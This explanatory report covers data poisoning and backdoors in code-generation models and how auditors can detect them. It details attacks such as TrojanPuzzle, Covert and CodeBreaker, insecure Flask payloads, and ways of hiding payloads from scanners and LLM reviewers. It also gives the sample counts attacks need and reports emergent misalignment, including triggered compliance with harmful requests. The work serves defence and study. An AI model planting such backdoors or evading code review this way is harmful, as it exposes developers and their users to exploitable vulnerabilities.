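# Auditing fine-tuning data for poisoned samples in code-generation models

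## What is poisoned data in a code model's fine-tuning set?

A code-generation model is a large language model that writes source code, either by continuing what a developer has begun or by turning a written description into a program. Products such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code rely on these models. Training one from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing power, so most organisations start with a base model that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples that suits their own work. The examples often come from public repositories, and often nobody at the organisation has read them.

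An attacker poisons training data by adding or altering examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. With code models, the attacker usually wants insecure code. The poisoned model works normally on almost every task, but on one kind of task it suggests a line that creates a security vulnerability in the developer's software. Auditing the fine-tuning data means searching it for poisoned examples, before or after training.

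### From public repositories to a released model

A fine-tuning run begins with collecting code. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), a study of poisoning attacks, provides a typical example. The study started with Python repositories on GitHub, dating from 2017 to 2022, that had at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, which roughly indicate popularity). It kept the 1,000 most popular from each quarter, which left about 24,000 repositories and 12 gigabytes of code. Other organisations download ready-made datasets, buy code from contractors or have another model write the examples.

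The researchers then filtered the data by removing duplicates, unreadable files, symbolic links (entries that point to another file) and files of extreme length, which left 8 gigabytes in 1,080,606 files. These steps are sensible, but they concern only the form of a file, so a file with a security hole passes if it is readable, of ordinary length and not a copy.

The next step is to turn the files into samples, the individual examples the model trains on. For code completion, a sample is usually a source file, or as much of one as fits into the model's input (2,048 tokens in this study, where a token is a word or a fragment of one). Nobody adds labels. The model trains by predicting each token from the tokens before it, so every line of the file is first a target for prediction and then part of the input for predicting what follows.

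For description-to-code tasks, each sample pairs a sentence or two of plain English with code that implements it. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) used pairs that averaged about 17 tokens of description and between 44 and 50 tokens of code. A poisoned pair in that study has the original description but an insecure version of the code that does the same job, so a reviewer who reads only the descriptions will find nothing odd.

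Training makes many small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each change makes the code in the samples a little more probable, whether that code is good or bad. Afterwards the organisation tests the model, usually on standard programming tasks, and releases it, for instance as an assistant inside its developers' editors. The people who rely on the model see its suggestions but not the files it was trained on.

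### A Flask page with two endings

Flask is a Python framework for web applications. A Flask application typically keeps its pages as templates, HTML files with gaps in them, and fills the gaps when somebody requests a page. Suppose that a developer is writing the function behind a profile page, which greets the visitor by a name taken from the web address. The safe ending calls Flask's own function:

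```python
def profile():
    username = request.args.get("username")
    return render_template("profile.html", username=username)
```

The unsafe ending opens the same template and passes it straight to jinja2, the template engine that Flask uses underneath:

```python
def profile():
    username = request.args.get("username")
    with open("profile.html") as page:
        return jinja2.Template(page.read()).render(username=username)
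```

The two pages are identical for a visitor called Anna but differ when the "name" contains HTML. With `render_template()`, Flask escapes the name, converting characters such as angle brackets into codes that a browser displays as plain text. The direct jinja2 call does no escaping unless the programmer switches it on. Without escaping, an attacker can send someone a link with JavaScript as the name, and the victim's browser will run that script as though it belonged to the site. This flaw is called cross-site scripting and is number 79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

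Much of the research on poisoned code models uses this example. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) shows an original file beside a poisoned sample, which differs only in replacing `render_template()` with the jinja2 call. The insecure call is the payload, the code that the attacker wants the model to produce. A model trained on enough such samples will offer the payload to developers writing a similar function. The next section covers how many samples are enough.

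An attacker who wants the payload to appear only under a further condition adds a trigger to the poisoned samples, such as a particular comment above the function. The model learns to produce the payload when the prompt contains the trigger, and this learned behaviour is called a backdoor. A developer whose code lacks the comment gets `render_template()` as usual. With triggerless poisoning, the ordinary task of rendering a Flask page is enough to produce the payload. Terms vary in the literature. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) use "poisoning attack" for the triggerless kind and "backdoor attack" for the kind with a trigger, while Aghakhani and colleagues call the ordinary task itself the "trigger context".

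The distinction between poisoning with a trigger and poisoning without one is less sharp in a trained model than in the definitions, because a backdoored model can produce the payload without the trigger. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* reports a test of a small model fine-tuned on 80,000 files, 160 of them planted. The model generated ten completions for each of 40 unfinished Flask functions. In the plainest attack, which used a comment as the trigger, 154 of the 400 completions contained the payload after one pass through the data. Without the comment in the prompt, 3 of 400 did. When the trigger was a line of code instead, the figures were 149 with it and 78 without it. A tester who knows nothing about the trigger therefore sometimes has a chance of seeing the payload.

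### Why ordinary coding benchmarks show no difference

The best-known coding benchmark, HumanEval, gives a model short descriptions of Python functions and runs the resulting code against tests. It measures whether the code works, and both endings of the profile page work. Either would pass a test that requested the page for Anna. Only a test that sent a script in place of the name and checked how the page treated it would distinguish them. HumanEval contains no web pages, so it doesn't include anything like the Flask task. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that current models have a success rate of over 95% on HumanEval, and a model could reach that score with a backdoor in place.

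In two studies, poisoning had little effect on a model's usual quality scores. The 2024 attack study compared its poisoned models with one trained only on clean files, and their HumanEval scores were no worse. It also measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts unseen text, on 10,000 held-out Python files. The clean model scored between 2.80 and 2.90 over three passes through the training data, and the poisoned models scored between 2.82 and 2.88. Improta raised the poisoned share of a training set from 0% to 20% and measured how closely the output matched reference solutions, using edit distance (the number of single-character changes between two texts) and BLEU-4 (their overlap in short runs of words). The scores varied negligibly between poisoning rates. Textual similarity is a weaker test than running the code, but the result suggests that even a very high poisoning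 rate need not affect the usual quality scores.

Benchmarks do reveal some deliberate poisons. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes a method meant to protect a code dataset from unauthorised use by adding fragments that make it useless for training. When 10% of the samples carried these fragments, the share of programming tasks that the model solved at the first attempt fell from 0.38 to 0.20. An attacker who wants developers to keep trusting the model, by contrast, has a strong reason to avoid damaging its general performance.

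### Poisoned code and merely insecure code

Honest developers often publish insecure code. In the portion of the 2024 collection that the researchers used as their source of clean files, 10 of 432,243 files already contained the direct jinja2 call, while 536 were relevant to the safe function. Presumably nobody planted the calls in those 10 files. The call also has legitimate uses, such as filling in a plain-text configuration file that no browser will render.

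A poisoned sample may be byte-for-byte identical to one of these files. It is poisoned because somebody put it there to change a model, and that purpose isn't visible in the file itself. Any evidence of it tends to lie outside the single file. The same careless line in ten unrelated projects looks like ordinary carelessness, but ten near-identical files suggest deliberate poisoning if they appeared in one week under new accounts, each with the same odd comment above the same call. An auditor who examines files one at a time cannot see this pattern.

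Poisoned samples also teach a model to write insecure code more efficiently than ordinary vulnerable code does. *Poison with Style* (2026) describes trying to produce a vulnerable model by fine-tuning on vulnerable files already in The Stack, a large public collection of source code. The results would disappoint an attacker. The paper attributes this mainly to the models' earlier safety training, and adds that files with the same weakness do such different things that a model would need a great many of them to learn the weakness. Poisoned samples are more concentrated because they repeat one insecure answer for one kind of task.

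Insecure code written without malice can still do harm. Aghakhani and colleagues cite studies in which Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, an early code model, made potentially dangerous suggestions with no attacker involved. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) also acknowledges that a bad completion can have causes other than poisoning, such as imbalanced data. If the only goal is a safer model, an organisation can remove the jinja2 call from its Flask samples without finding out who wrote it or why. Intent matters for the next steps, because one planted file is a reason to look for others by the same attacker and to distrust the source that supplied it.

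### What an audit can examine

An audit can examine the data's origin, its contents and the behaviour of the model trained on it. The record of a sample's origin is called its provenance. For the Flask file, this includes the repository it came from, the account that published it, the date it was collected, and whether the copy in the training set still matches the one the organisation downloaded. Provenance can show that a file was replaced after download or came from a suspicious source, but a file with a perfect record may have been malicious from the start.

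An auditor can examine the contents of the fine-tuning set or the behaviour of the fine-tuned model. A scanner can search the samples for the jinja2 call, a person can read them, and statistical tests can look for groups of samples that a model encodes unusually. To test behaviour, an auditor gives the model unfinished Flask functions and checks how it completes them. Yan and colleagues make such prompts by cutting ordinary files off just before the call to `render_template()`. If the model keeps proposing the unsafe ending, something in its training caused it to, but the test does not identify the responsible file.

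### Measuring what a check finds

Research on these checks uses the same few measures, which can all be defined from one set of counts. Improta ran Semgrep, which searches code for known unsafe patterns without executing it, on 1,200 training samples, 60 of them poisoned.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Clean samples | 80 | 1,060 | 1,140 |
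| Total | 115 | 1,085 | 1,200 |

Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the check finds, here 35 of 60, or 58%. Some papers instead give the false negative rate, the share it misses, which here is 42%. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, 35 of 115, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that the check wrongly flags, 80 of 1,140, or 7%. Accuracy is the share of all samples that the check sorts correctly, 91%. It is nearly useless here because a tool that flagged nothing would score 95%.

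A low false positive rate can also mislead when poisoned samples are rare. Gao and colleagues tested a tool for tracing bad completions on a set of 80,000 clean files and 20 planted ones. In one of their Flask experiments, it wrongly flagged 40 clean files, a rate that rounds to 0.00. Even if the tool caught all 20 planted files, two-thirds of the files it flagged would be clean. A person can easily read 40 extra files, so this may still be a good result in practice.

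Attack success rate is the share of targeted prompts for which the poisoned model produces the payload, so it measures the model rather than the check. It depends on how many completions the model generates per prompt. In the Flask experiment with the comment trigger, 154 of 400 completions (38.5%) contained the payload, while 22 of the 40 unfinished functions used as prompts (55%) drew it at least once in ten completions. Both figures come from whichever of three randomness settings gave the attack its best result.

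The original papers differ in what they count. Yan and colleagues report precision and recall for whole models that their scanner judged poisoned or clean, not for individual samples. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, a "false positive" is a payload that the model produced without the trigger, not a false alarm in an audit.

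## How does poisoned code get in, and how little is enough?

To train someone else's model to write the jinja2 call from the Flask example, an attacker has to get enough poisoned files into its training set. Researchers have measured fairly well how many files this takes, but there is much less evidence about how often anyone has tried it outside a laboratory.

### Public repositories with bought popularity

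Anyone with a GitHub account can publish a repository, but getting it selected for a dataset is harder because organisations that collect code often keep only popular projects. The 2024 attack study, for instance, required at least 100 stars. But stars can be bought, and *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes merchants who sell them in batches of 50 or 100, groups whose members star one another's projects, and advertising campaigns that offer gifts for a star.

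To measure the trade, the researchers built a tool, StarScout, and ran it on a public archive of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024. StarScout looks for accounts that starred one repository and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within short periods. Genuine users might do either by chance, so the tool excludes repositories with fewer than 50 suspect stars. It found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, just under 2% of the 326 million in the archive, and 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns. The activity rose sharply in 2024.

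These are estimates, since nobody has a complete list of fake stars. When the researchers tested StarScout on a confirmed malware campaign that had used fake stars, it detected 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. Up to 90% of what the tool flagged had also disappeared from GitHub, a far higher proportion than among random repositories and accounts.

Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived repositories containing malware. One such repository looked like a blockchain application but stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. It had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake, so it would have passed the 2024 study's 100-star minimum. The study also kept only the 1,000 most popular projects from each quarter, a rule that would presumably have cost an attacker more to satisfy.

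The results from He and colleagues make a star count poor evidence that real developers have looked at a project. They don't show that anyone has bought stars to poison a model, and the malware in the study targeted people who download and run code. Suspect stars also don't prove that a project's owner did anything wrong, because fake accounts seem to star well-known projects as camouflage.

Deleting a malicious repository doesn't remove copies already collected for a training set, and an auditor who later finds one can no longer look at the account behind it. An attacker might also use a legitimately popular project, by breaking into a maintainer's account or becoming a maintainer. He et al. mention fake stars as one way to build the reputation needed to become one.

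### Datasets downloaded from hubs

Anyone with an account can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and a popular dataset can reach many organisations. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how a poisoned dataset or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine. The paper is about coding agents, which run commands as well as write code, so a payload may take effect before any developer has read it.

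A malicious dataset caused a serious incident at Hugging Face in July 2026, but it didn't involve training. According to the company's 16 July statement, quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads and ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

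That dataset did its damage when software opened it, whereas a poisoned sample does nothing until a model trains on it. A hub can therefore block every dataset that tries to run code and still distribute poisoned data.

### Web addresses whose content changes

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. If a domain on the list expires, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image datasets.

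Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which publishes copies of itself on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made just before a copy is taken can remain in that copy even if volunteers soon reverse it on the live site. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites their estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common dataset for training language models. Carlini and colleagues showed that these attacks were feasible and affordable, but did not poison anyone's model.

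The equivalent for code is a list of repository addresses that doesn't specify versions. A repository's owner, or anyone who takes over the account, can change the files after the person who compiled the list has checked them.

### Contractors and logged user data

A contractor who writes fine-tuning samples could insert poisoned code without having to make a repository popular, because the customer has already agreed to use the work. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate such contractors, but add that there is less research on how practical this is than on poisoning public web data. The customer at least knows who supplied the samples, while a collector of public code usually doesn't.

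An organisation that trains on logs from its own coding assistant lets every user contribute to the training set. A user could submit the same insecure code many times, or mark an insecure suggestion as good. How much of this code would reach the training set depends on how the organisation selects and filters the logs.

Outsiders can also poison fine-tuning data through recordings of coding agents at work. An agent may open a web page that contains hidden instructions and follow them. If the recording goes into a fine-tuning set, the next model learns from those actions as if they were good examples. So far, the evidence for this route comes from experiments.

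### Confirmed cases

In July 2026, Semgrep, which makes the code scanner of the same name, wrote in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open-source model. The essay also argues that nobody can reliably detect such tampering. If that is true, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that poisoning is rare.

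In a survey by the compliance company IO, 26% of organisations reported suffering AI data poisoning in a single year. This figure is hard to interpret because an organisation can report poisoning without having traced a model's bad output to a planted sample, and because it isn't specific to code models.

The firmer evidence comes from researchers who poison their own models. Their experiments show how many samples an attack needs, but not how common attacks are.

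### 250 documents for models of very different sizes

Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attacker could poison a model with a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data. Researchers used to express the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage, which implied that large models are hard to poison. An attacker who needed 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens would have to plant 260 million tokens.

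The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size received about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, and the two smaller sizes also had versions with half and double that amount, making eight set-ups. The team planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each set-up and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

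The planted documents began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally unless its prompt contained the trigger, which would make it produce gibberish. To test for this, the team had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

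The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, where perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. Anthropic notes in its summary of the work that with 500 documents, most of the models' curves stayed within one another's error bars throughout training.

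The team ran another experiment to separate the effect of the number of poisoned samples from the effect of their percentage. They took Pythia 6.9B, an openly published model, from halfway through its training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 0.1% and 5% of the data was poisoned. At lower percentages the attack took longer to work, but it reached a given success rate after roughly the same number of poisoned samples.

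### The same pattern in fine-tuning

An organisation that adapts an existing model will care more about the fine-tuning experiments. Souly and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that normally refuses harmful requests, and fine-tuned it to comply when the prompt contained a trigger. They mixed the poisoned samples into sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples and took the median of five runs per setting. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, and the hundredfold increase in clean data made very little difference. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests.

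The team found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack that switches the model to German passed an 80% success rate at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. In the largest set, 90 samples are 0.09% of the data.

They also fitted a formula to the German results. With *n* for the size of the fine-tuning set and *β* for the number of poisoned samples, it is

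attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

Each extra poisoned sample shrinks the exponent by a tenth, and the success rate approaches 100% as the exponent approaches zero. A larger *n* lowers the rate, but a few more poisoned samples offset this. By this formula, an attacker needs about 32 poisoned samples for 80% success in a set of 1,000 and about 37 in a set of 100,000. The actual runs needed more, and the researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so the formula is better read as a description of the trend than as a safe limit.

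The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes with each training step. When the team lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 in a set of the same size. GPT-3.5-turbo also needed more poisoned samples than Llama before it would comply with harmful requests. The team couldn't say why, since OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

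### What clean training does to a backdoor

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In the Pythia experiments, the attack success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 additional steps. In the Llama experiments, where all the poisoned samples came at the beginning of fine-tuning, the success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean samples.

Training against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. As a rough imitation of safety training, the team fine-tuned two poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such samples brought the success rate below 30%. These samples directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour, which was to answer in German. A defender who doesn't know the payload can't choose samples so well.

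Souly and colleagues say they didn't test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, the stages that turn a newly trained model into a finished assistant. They describe earlier results on this as inconclusive. Even if post-training does weaken backdoors, that may not help an organisation that fine-tunes a finished model. If the poisoned set is the last data the model trains on before release, there will be no later training to weaken the backdoor.

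These backdoors made models produce gibberish, switch language or comply with harmful requests. None involved insecure code, which is a larger gap for this report. An insecure call has to appear in the right place in a working program, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour requires more samples.

### Sample counts for code models

Experiments on code models suggest that the numbers are of a similar order. The 2024 attack study, for instance, planted 160 files among 80,000.

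*Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports a higher success rate with a simpler payload. The researchers altered 200 of the 20,000 samples in a public set of programming problems. They wanted the model to import "bs5" instead of "bs4", the usual name for the Beautiful Soup library, when it wrote a program to extract data from web pages. An attacker who had published malware under the false name could then infect the computer of anyone who ran the program. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, partly because an import line is distinctive and easy to learn, according to the paper.

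The 200 altered samples covered many kinds of programming, but the researchers deliberately left out web scraping. The model still applied the false import to a web-scraping task. An auditor who was worried about web scraping and checked only the web-scraping samples would have missed all 200.

The smallest share of poisoned samples comes from a second-hand account. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a blog post by the security company AISLE, mentions a 2025 study that produced a working backdoor with about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000.

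| Experiment | Poisoned samples | Whole set | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 attack study, insecure Flask code | 160 | 80,000 | 0.2% | Payload in 38.5% of completions with the trigger |
| *Thought-Transfer*, false package name | 200 | 20,000 | 1% | 98% success |
| 2025 study cited by AISLE | about 20 | 450,000 | 0.004% | "Working backdoor" |
| Souly and colleagues, switch to German | 50 to 90 | 100,000 | 0.05% to 0.09% | Over 80% success |

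The success rates aren't comparable because the payloads and tests differed. The table lists amounts that worked, but smaller amounts might have worked too. Still, based on the table, an auditor can reasonably plan for tens or hundreds of poisoned samples in sets of many thousands.

### Ten examples for under 100 dollars

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, reported an experiment in which she poisoned an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Digital Trends reports that it took about an hour and cost less than $100.

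She first fine-tuned the model to make a harmless change of style, writing JavaScript names in snake case (`user_name`) instead of the usual camel case (`userName`). The model used snake case even when its instructions specifically asked for camel case. She then moved on to insecure code, and after ten training examples the model consistently wrote code that was vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. She also found that larger models were easier to poison. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work by Bowen and colleagues that reached the same conclusion.

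The ten-example result is difficult to compare with the others because neither Digital Trends nor the French site Developpez, in *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, gives the size of the fine-tuning set, the name of the model or a success rate. If the ten examples made up most of the set, the experiment is weak evidence of what ten files would do among 100,000. Both articles call the result a backdoor, but neither describes a trigger, so the model may have written the vulnerable code for ordinary prompts.

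Paxton-Fear also ran the fine-tuning herself, like an attacker who poisons a model and then offers it for download. An organisation that uses such a model as its base won't find the ten examples in its own data. Developpez also describes a similar experiment by David Kaplan of the security company Origin. His model, intended for drug research, secretly sent data out through an email tool.

### When insecure code changes more than the code

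Insecure training samples can also affect a model's behavior outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 samples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were what the researchers call misaligned. For example, it recommended dangerous actions or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

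The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, even though the assistant's code was just as insecure. In another version of the training data, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise.

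One explanation is that people who hand over insecure code without saying so are more likely than average to be malicious, and that the model learns to imitate such people in general. Critics object that inexperienced programmers regularly write code with the same flaws without meaning harm. This is a reasonable objection to the explanation, but it doesn't undermine the result, because the researchers compared the model before and after fine-tuning.

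Other teams have since produced the effect with different data. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, in models with as few as 500 million parameters. OpenAI researchers reported that year that a few hundred harmless samples were enough to restore normal behaviour in an affected model.

In the main 2025 experiment, every sample in the fine-tuning set was insecure. The experiment gives no reason to expect that a few dozen planted files in a large clean set would make a model misbehave in general. The danger is more obvious for an organisation that fine-tunes on a narrow collection of poor code, whether or not an attacker was involved.

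A later paper, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), treats the effect as one case of a more general pattern, in which models trained on a very narrow kind of unusual behaviour can extend it far beyond the training examples. In one experiment, a model trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer unrelated questions as though it were the nineteenth century. The paper calls such behaviour "hard to predict from the training set alone", which is a problem for an auditor whose main evidence is the training set.

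## What traces do different poisoning attacks leave in the data?

An auditor might notice the payload in a poisoned sample or, if the attack uses one, the trigger. The earliest attack on code completion models left both visible. Later researchers hid the payload from code scanners, and some then chose triggers that no reader would see in the text. Some attacks leave a trace in each poisoned file, while others leave one that appears only across a group of files.

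### Insecure code in plain view

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first poisoning attack on code completion models. The attack aims to make the model recommend one of three insecure settings: an encryption mode called ECB, the obsolete security protocol SSLv3, or too few rounds of computation when turning a password into an encryption key. ECB encrypts each block of a message separately, so identical blocks still match after encryption. In the poisoned files, the insecure setting appears in ordinary code, such as `MODE_ECB` where a careful programmer might write `MODE_CBC`. A text search finds the setting in poisoned files, but it also finds every use that isn't malicious.

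The researchers inserted the relevant line at a random place in existing source files, checking only that the result was still valid Python. A file that draws charts might therefore contain an unrelated encryption call. Most of the attacks used 800 insecure files. Some also reused the same 800 originals with a secure setting or with harmless code from the same module, so the poisoned set could contain three near-copies of a file.

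In a targeted version of the attack, the model recommends the insecure setting only in code from a particular company, repository or developer. The trigger is text that identifies the target's files, such as a copyright notice, an author's email address or the name of an internal module. An auditor could spot this text in files that don't belong to the target. When Schuster and colleagues poisoned the training data of a GPT-2-based model this way, they used 3,000 insecure files and 3,000 secure ones. They repeated the identifying text eleven times in each insecure file, a few lines apart, so a human reader would almost certainly notice it.

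The study's main figures come from a stronger form of attack, in which the researchers fine-tuned an already trained model directly on the poisoned files. After the untargeted attack, the GPT-2 model's top suggestion was ECB in 100% of cases, up from 0%. An attack on one repository raised that share from 0% to 73% there, but the model almost never put ECB first in other repositories. In a separate case study, the model's confidence in the insecure protocol SSLv3 fell from 12.4% to 0.7% on four files from projects the attack did not target. An auditor who tested only those files would have concluded that the poisoned model was safer than the original.

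A targeted attack can evade general tests of a model's behaviour, but a scanner can still detect its payload. Aghakhani and colleagues later left the payload exposed in the same way for the Flask example, and a single existing Semgrep rule found every poisoned file.

A fixed comment is even easier to find. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), 140 of the 160 planted files were altered copies of 20 originals, and with the comment trigger all 140 contained the same sentence. The researchers made the copies partly to give each attack the same number of files. A real attacker could start from 140 different files and leave no duplicates.

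### Payloads inside comments

Scanners such as Semgrep generally ignore comments and docstrings, the blocks of text that document Python code. Aghakhani and colleagues exploited this in an attack called Covert, which places an entire source file, including the insecure call, inside a docstring. The model still learns from this text and later writes the insecure call in working code.

The Covert attack is easy to recognise from its docstrings. A docstring normally describes a function in prose, perhaps with a short example, but Covert's contain imports and complete functions. The payload also appears there word for word, so a text search of the whole file will find it.

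The same researchers designed TrojanPuzzle to defeat that search. It also uses docstrings, but it leaves one word of the payload out of the poisoned data. In the Flask example, the missing word is `render`. Each copy of a file has a random word in its place, and the same random word appears in an earlier import line. The model learns that the two words match, so it can complete the insecure call when a developer's own import line contains `render`.

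An auditor can find TrojanPuzzle by comparing files. In the experiment, each of ten original files appeared sixteen times, and the copies differed only in the substituted word. Even a single copy is odd, because it tries to import a name from Flask that doesn't exist there.

The researchers fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on 80,000 files, 160 of them poisoned. They tested four weaknesses separately and counted an attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of ten completions contained the payload. Averaged over the four weaknesses and three passes through the data, the attack using openly insecure code succeeded on 41.88% of prompts, Covert on 41.25% and TrojanPuzzle on 20.42%. With fifty completions per prompt, TrojanPuzzle reached 38.54%.

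Covert did much worse in the 2024 study's Flask test, where the researchers repeated these attacks with a comment as the trigger. After one pass through the data, the open payload appeared in 154 of 400 completions, Covert's in 25 and TrojanPuzzle's in 14. The researchers note that an organisation can defeat both docstring attacks by removing comments before training, although this also removes useful training material.

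A payload is also easier to spot if honest programmers rarely write it. Aghakhani and colleagues found the direct jinja2 call seven times in 18,310 public repositories, compared with 87 times for an unsafe way of loading YAML configuration files and 504 times for `send_file`, a Flask function that can expose files outside the intended folder. The attacks worked best with the two more common payloads. The researchers suspect that the base model had already seen more of them in its earlier training, so the poison had less to change. Even before poisoning, the base model produced the `send_file` weakness for 12.5% of prompts when given ten attempts. Auditors may therefore have the most trouble distinguishing easily taught payloads from ordinary carelessness.

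The payload for the fourth weakness is a database query whose only trace is two extra characters, the quotation marks around a placeholder (`'%s'` instead of `%s`). According to the paper, they can undo the protection against SQL injection, in which a visitor's input becomes part of a database command. A person reading quickly could easily mistake them for a stylistic choice.

### Code rewritten to get past scanners

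The 2024 study introduced CodeBreaker, which puts the payload in working code, so removing comments does not remove it. The payload does the same thing as the direct jinja2 call, but the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite it until common scanners no longer detected it. They also made versions intended to pass review by a language model.

The rewriting leaves unusual lines. In the Flask example, the mildest version loads jinja2 by name while the program is running and then calls it by an alias, whereas most programmers would import it at the top of the file. The version meant to pass a review by GPT-4 also encodes the library's name in base64, which represents data as letters and digits. A third version, meant to pass a review by ChatGPT, assembles the name from scattered characters. These techniques have legitimate uses, but no obvious purpose in a function that displays a profile page.

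The researchers had to change the code more to get past more capable reviewers. They scored each payload by how much of the original's grammatical structure it kept, with 1 meaning no change. The three Flask versions scored 0.88, 0.75 and 0.69. The versions of one payload that uses MD5, an outdated hash function, scored only about 0.3 when written to get past GPT-4. Code altered this heavily may well look strange to a person, even if an automated reviewer accepts it.

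Rewriting the payload had a mixed effect on the attack's success in the Flask test with the comment trigger. After one pass through the data, the scanner-evading payload appeared in 178 of 400 completions and the GPT-4 version in 185, compared with 154 for the plain call. The longer ChatGPT version appeared in 118. After two and three passes, all three rewritten versions appeared less often than the plain call. The model learns the disguise along with the insecure code, so scanning its suggestions in the developer's editor has the same problem as scanning the training data.

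### Dead code and renamed identifiers

A trigger can be dead code, which has no effect on the program because it never runs or nothing uses its result. An example is a branch whose condition is always false. An attacker can also rename identifiers, the names of variables and functions, because the program works the same way whatever they are called.

A dead-code trigger adds an unusual line to the sample. Common programming tools can find unused variables and unreachable branches, but in a large corpus most of these will be left over from ordinary development. A renamed identifier stands out as a rare token only if the new name is unusual. For both kinds of trigger, repeated use near the same insecure call is better evidence of poisoning than an unusual line or name.

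*Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (Improta, 2024) includes a review which found that much of the earlier research on backdoors in code models concerned models that search code or classify it, for instance as defective or not. A trigger that works on such a model won't necessarily work as well on one that writes code.

The 2024 study is a closer comparison because it used import lines as triggers in a code completion model. One trigger, `import freq`, has no connection with Flask. After one pass through the data, the GPT-4 version of CodeBreaker appeared in 161 of 400 completions when the prompt included this line and in 80 when it didn't. Another trigger was `from flask import render_template`, which many Flask developers write anyway. For this trigger, the counts were 175 with the line and 31 without it.

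An ordinary import like this leaves no trace of its own, and developers activate the backdoor without any help from the attacker. Without the trigger, the payload became rarer as training went on, appearing in only 12 of 400 completions for either import line after three passes. A tester who didn't know the trigger would therefore have been less likely to see it.

### Safe code replaced by an unsafe equivalent

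A triggerless attack doesn't need a strange comment or import line. Improta (2024) proposes one that replaces the code in fewer than 3% of a dataset's description-and-code pairs with an insecure equivalent and adds no samples. In one example, `gets` replaces `fgets`. Both C functions read a line of text, but `gets` doesn't check whether the text fits in the memory set aside for it.

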